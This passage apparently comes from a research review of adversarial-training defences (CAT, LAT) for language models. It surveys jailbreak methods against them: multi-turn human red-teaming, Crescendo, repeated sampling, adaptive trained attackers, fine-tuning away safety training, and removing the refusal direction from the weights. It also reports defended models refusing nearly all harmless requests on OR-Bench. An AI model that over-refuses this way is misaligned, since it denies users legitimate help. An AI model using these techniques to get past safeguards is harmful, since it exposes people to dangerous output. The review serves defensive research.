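CAT again blocked most GCG attacks but did little against PAIR. On Llama 2, it made both rewording attacks succeed more often, and even plain harmful requests got through more often. One possible reason is that seven eighths of CAT's usual training data is harmless conversations, and fine-tuning on harmless data can erode the refusals a model learned earlier. Llama 2 may have been more affected because its refusals were unusually strong before CAT.

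LAT blocked almost every attack, but the Llama 2 version's MT-Bench score fell from 6.3 to 1.9 out of 10. Many of the blocked attacks probably failed because the model could no longer answer anything well.

Le and colleagues propose a different repair, which keeps LAT's perturbations but trains the model on 66 short statements about personality that it should agree or disagree with, such as "I choose words with care". The training data contains no harmful requests. On Llama 3, this method matched LAT's robustness and kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability. However, the model refused 97.3% of the harmless requests in the hard part of OR-Bench, compared with 99.6% for LAT. Both models seem to refuse nearly everything that looks dangerous, which would also block many reworded attacks. On Llama 2, the version that preserved usefulness hardly improved robustness.

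### Conversations with human attackers

In CAT and LAT, each training example is a harmful request followed directly by a refusal. In a long conversation, someone can approach the same goal through a series of questions that each look innocent, so there may be no message that resembles the training prompts.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences on versions of Llama 3 8B. The attackers were experienced red-teamers, whose job is to find ways around a model's safeguards. They had a chat window, no access to the model's internals and up to 30 minutes per attempt, and up to three of them could try each request in turn. The study used 240 requests from HarmBench, including contextual ones, and compared the results with those of six automated attacks that each send a single prompt.

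| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (its creators' own tests) | 70.4% |

Only LAT is adversarial training. DERTA teaches a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, and CYGNET is a closed model that uses circuit breakers. Li and colleagues did not test CAT.

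If anything, the LAT figure is too low. Li and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both classified the answer as harmful, and the GPT-4o check excluded 11.3% of the LAT jailbreaks that the reviewers had approved. Without that check, the success rate would be about 85%.

More than 90% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation. The human attackers could also use their creativity, choose among three settings for the randomness of the answers, and react to the model's replies. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison with the automated attacks. They suggest limiting human attackers to a single turn to measure how much the conversation contributes.

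The study also has no result for human attacks on the original Llama 3, so it can't show how much protection LAT added. Successful attacks on LAT took 17.3 minutes on average, longer than for any other defence. Several red-teamers called the LAT model one of the hardest they had worked on, while one found it only marginally harder to break than the original Llama 3. Red-teamers also noticed that once the model started refusing, it tended to keep refusing even when they returned to harmless topics.

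*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) later automated the conversation with Crescendo, an attack in which a language model leads the target towards a harmful goal step by step. In tests of ten goals with 20 attempts at each, circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate only slightly compared with the original Llama 3 8B. The same defence had held a range of single-prompt attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. This makes it more likely that conversations themselves are part of the problem, though the result also comes from a defence other than adversarial training.

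CAT has not been tested against attacks spread over several turns. All six attacks that Fu and Wang used send a single prompt, and although PAIR runs for several rounds, it uses them to improve that prompt. Since CAT is weak against rewording, there is little reason to expect it to do better than LAT in a long conversation. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful jailbreak conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, partly so that developers could train on them. CAT could naturally be extended by perturbing the embeddings of such conversations, as MixAT does with reworded requests.

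### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses once may comply on another try. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, 1,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. An attacker needs only one, and can divide the available compute between improving the prompt and resending it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore argues that evaluations should treat the number of samples as part of the attack.

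Success rates averaged over several tries, such as Fu and Wang's, hide this.

CAT holds up well when the attacker simply repeats the request. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B with CAT gave no harmful answer in 100,000 tries, which puts the average rate per try below about 0.003%. CAT also stopped most or all of the Best-of-N attacks, while circuit breakers did much worse against them.

These results suggest that CAT makes models refuse very reliably when requests still resemble the training prompts, even if their letters and words are scrambled. The smoothing explanation predicts roughly this.

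### Attacks designed around the defence

Testing a defence on a fixed set of old jailbreaks reveals little about how well it resists an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In one of their methods, a language model proposes attack prompts, receives a score for each, and is trained on those scores to propose better ones. PAIR also uses a language model to attack, but doesn't update its weights.

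Neither CAT nor LAT was among the 12 defences:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markers to the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on attack data.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor filter what goes into or comes out of the model.
- Data Sentinel and MELON look for signs that hidden instructions have taken over the model.

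Most of these defences are against prompt injection. Circuit breakers are the closest to continuous adversarial training (CAT), and the trained attacker succeeded against them on 100% of HarmBench requests.

Nasr and colleagues write that only adversarial training that optimises its attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and that it does so for the space of attacks used in the optimisation. CAT runs a new search at every training step, but it searches over shifted embeddings, not reworded requests. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect CAT to withstand an attacker who adapts the wording.

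Nobody appears to have run such a trained attacker against CAT. The nearest test is the adaptive attack in the 2024 paper, which failed against two CAT models, but it was not designed with CAT in mind.

In a broad test by Assogba and colleagues, LAT reached high peak safety against mostly fixed attacks. They applied 12 known jailbreaks to 404 harmful requests, which gave 4,848 prompts, and added PAIR as a thirteenth attack. Human attackers, by contrast, had a 75.4% success rate against LAT. This difference fits the warning by Nasr and colleagues about fixed test sets, although the test with human attackers used a different version of LAT.

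Researchers advise developers to let skilled people attack a defence with full knowledge of how it works. On a selection of the researchers' own test cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition together broke every case.

### Undoing the training

CAT changes a model's weights, so someone who can edit the weights may be able to reverse it. CAT stores its changes in small LoRA matrices. If a developer publishes these separately, the simplest attack is to leave them out, which restores the original model without any training. Merging the matrices into the model's weights prevents this, but a user may still be able to undo CAT by fine-tuning the merged model.

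Fine-tuning can easily remove ordinary safety training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) reviews experiments in which researchers did this with 100 question-and-answer pairs or, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4, with as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones. None of these experiments involved CAT or LAT, and no published study seems to have measured how many examples it takes to undo CAT's defence against jailbreaks.

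There is little reason to expect CAT to be much more durable. Its search perturbs only the prompt, so the model doesn't learn to keep refusing after its weights change. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning, mostly suppresses harmful abilities rather than removing them. If so, an attacker only has to undo the suppression, which takes less data than teaching a new ability.

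A related attack removes the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues tested this by removing it from the models' activations, but an attacker can make the same change permanently in the weights. CAT models often gave harmful answers after the change, while ReFAT models, which are trained with the direction removed, resisted the attack much better. ReFAT is the only repair in this group with test results, and it addresses only this edit, not fine-tuning in general.

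Abbas and colleagues found that the LAT version of Llama 2 7B resisted refusal directions taken from other models but was more vulnerable to its own direction than the other trained models were to theirs. They think LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, which makes it easier to find and remove. Anyone with the weights can estimate a model's own direction, so resisting directions from other models is of little help.

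A provider that keeps its weights private faces these attacks only if it lets customers fine-tune the model, and it can then test each customized version before use. A developer that releases its weights has no such control.

### Larger models and deployed systems

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try CAT on models with 70 billion or more. The largest CAT models with published results are the 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. On both, at least one attack succeeded for more than four fifths of the test requests, so there is no sign that larger models solve the problem.

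Li and colleagues attacked CYGNET through its developer's interface. CYGNET is closer to a deployed product, but it is built on Llama 3 8B and does not use continuous adversarial training.

Researchers have measured jailbreaks on deployed frontier models but have not tested CAT on them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and counting an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP and PAP, which both reword the request, had a combined success rate of 2.72% on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers caused most of the failures, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. CAT models are also more vulnerable to rewording than to distorted text, but the study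 measured complete systems, so its results can't be traced to a particular training method.
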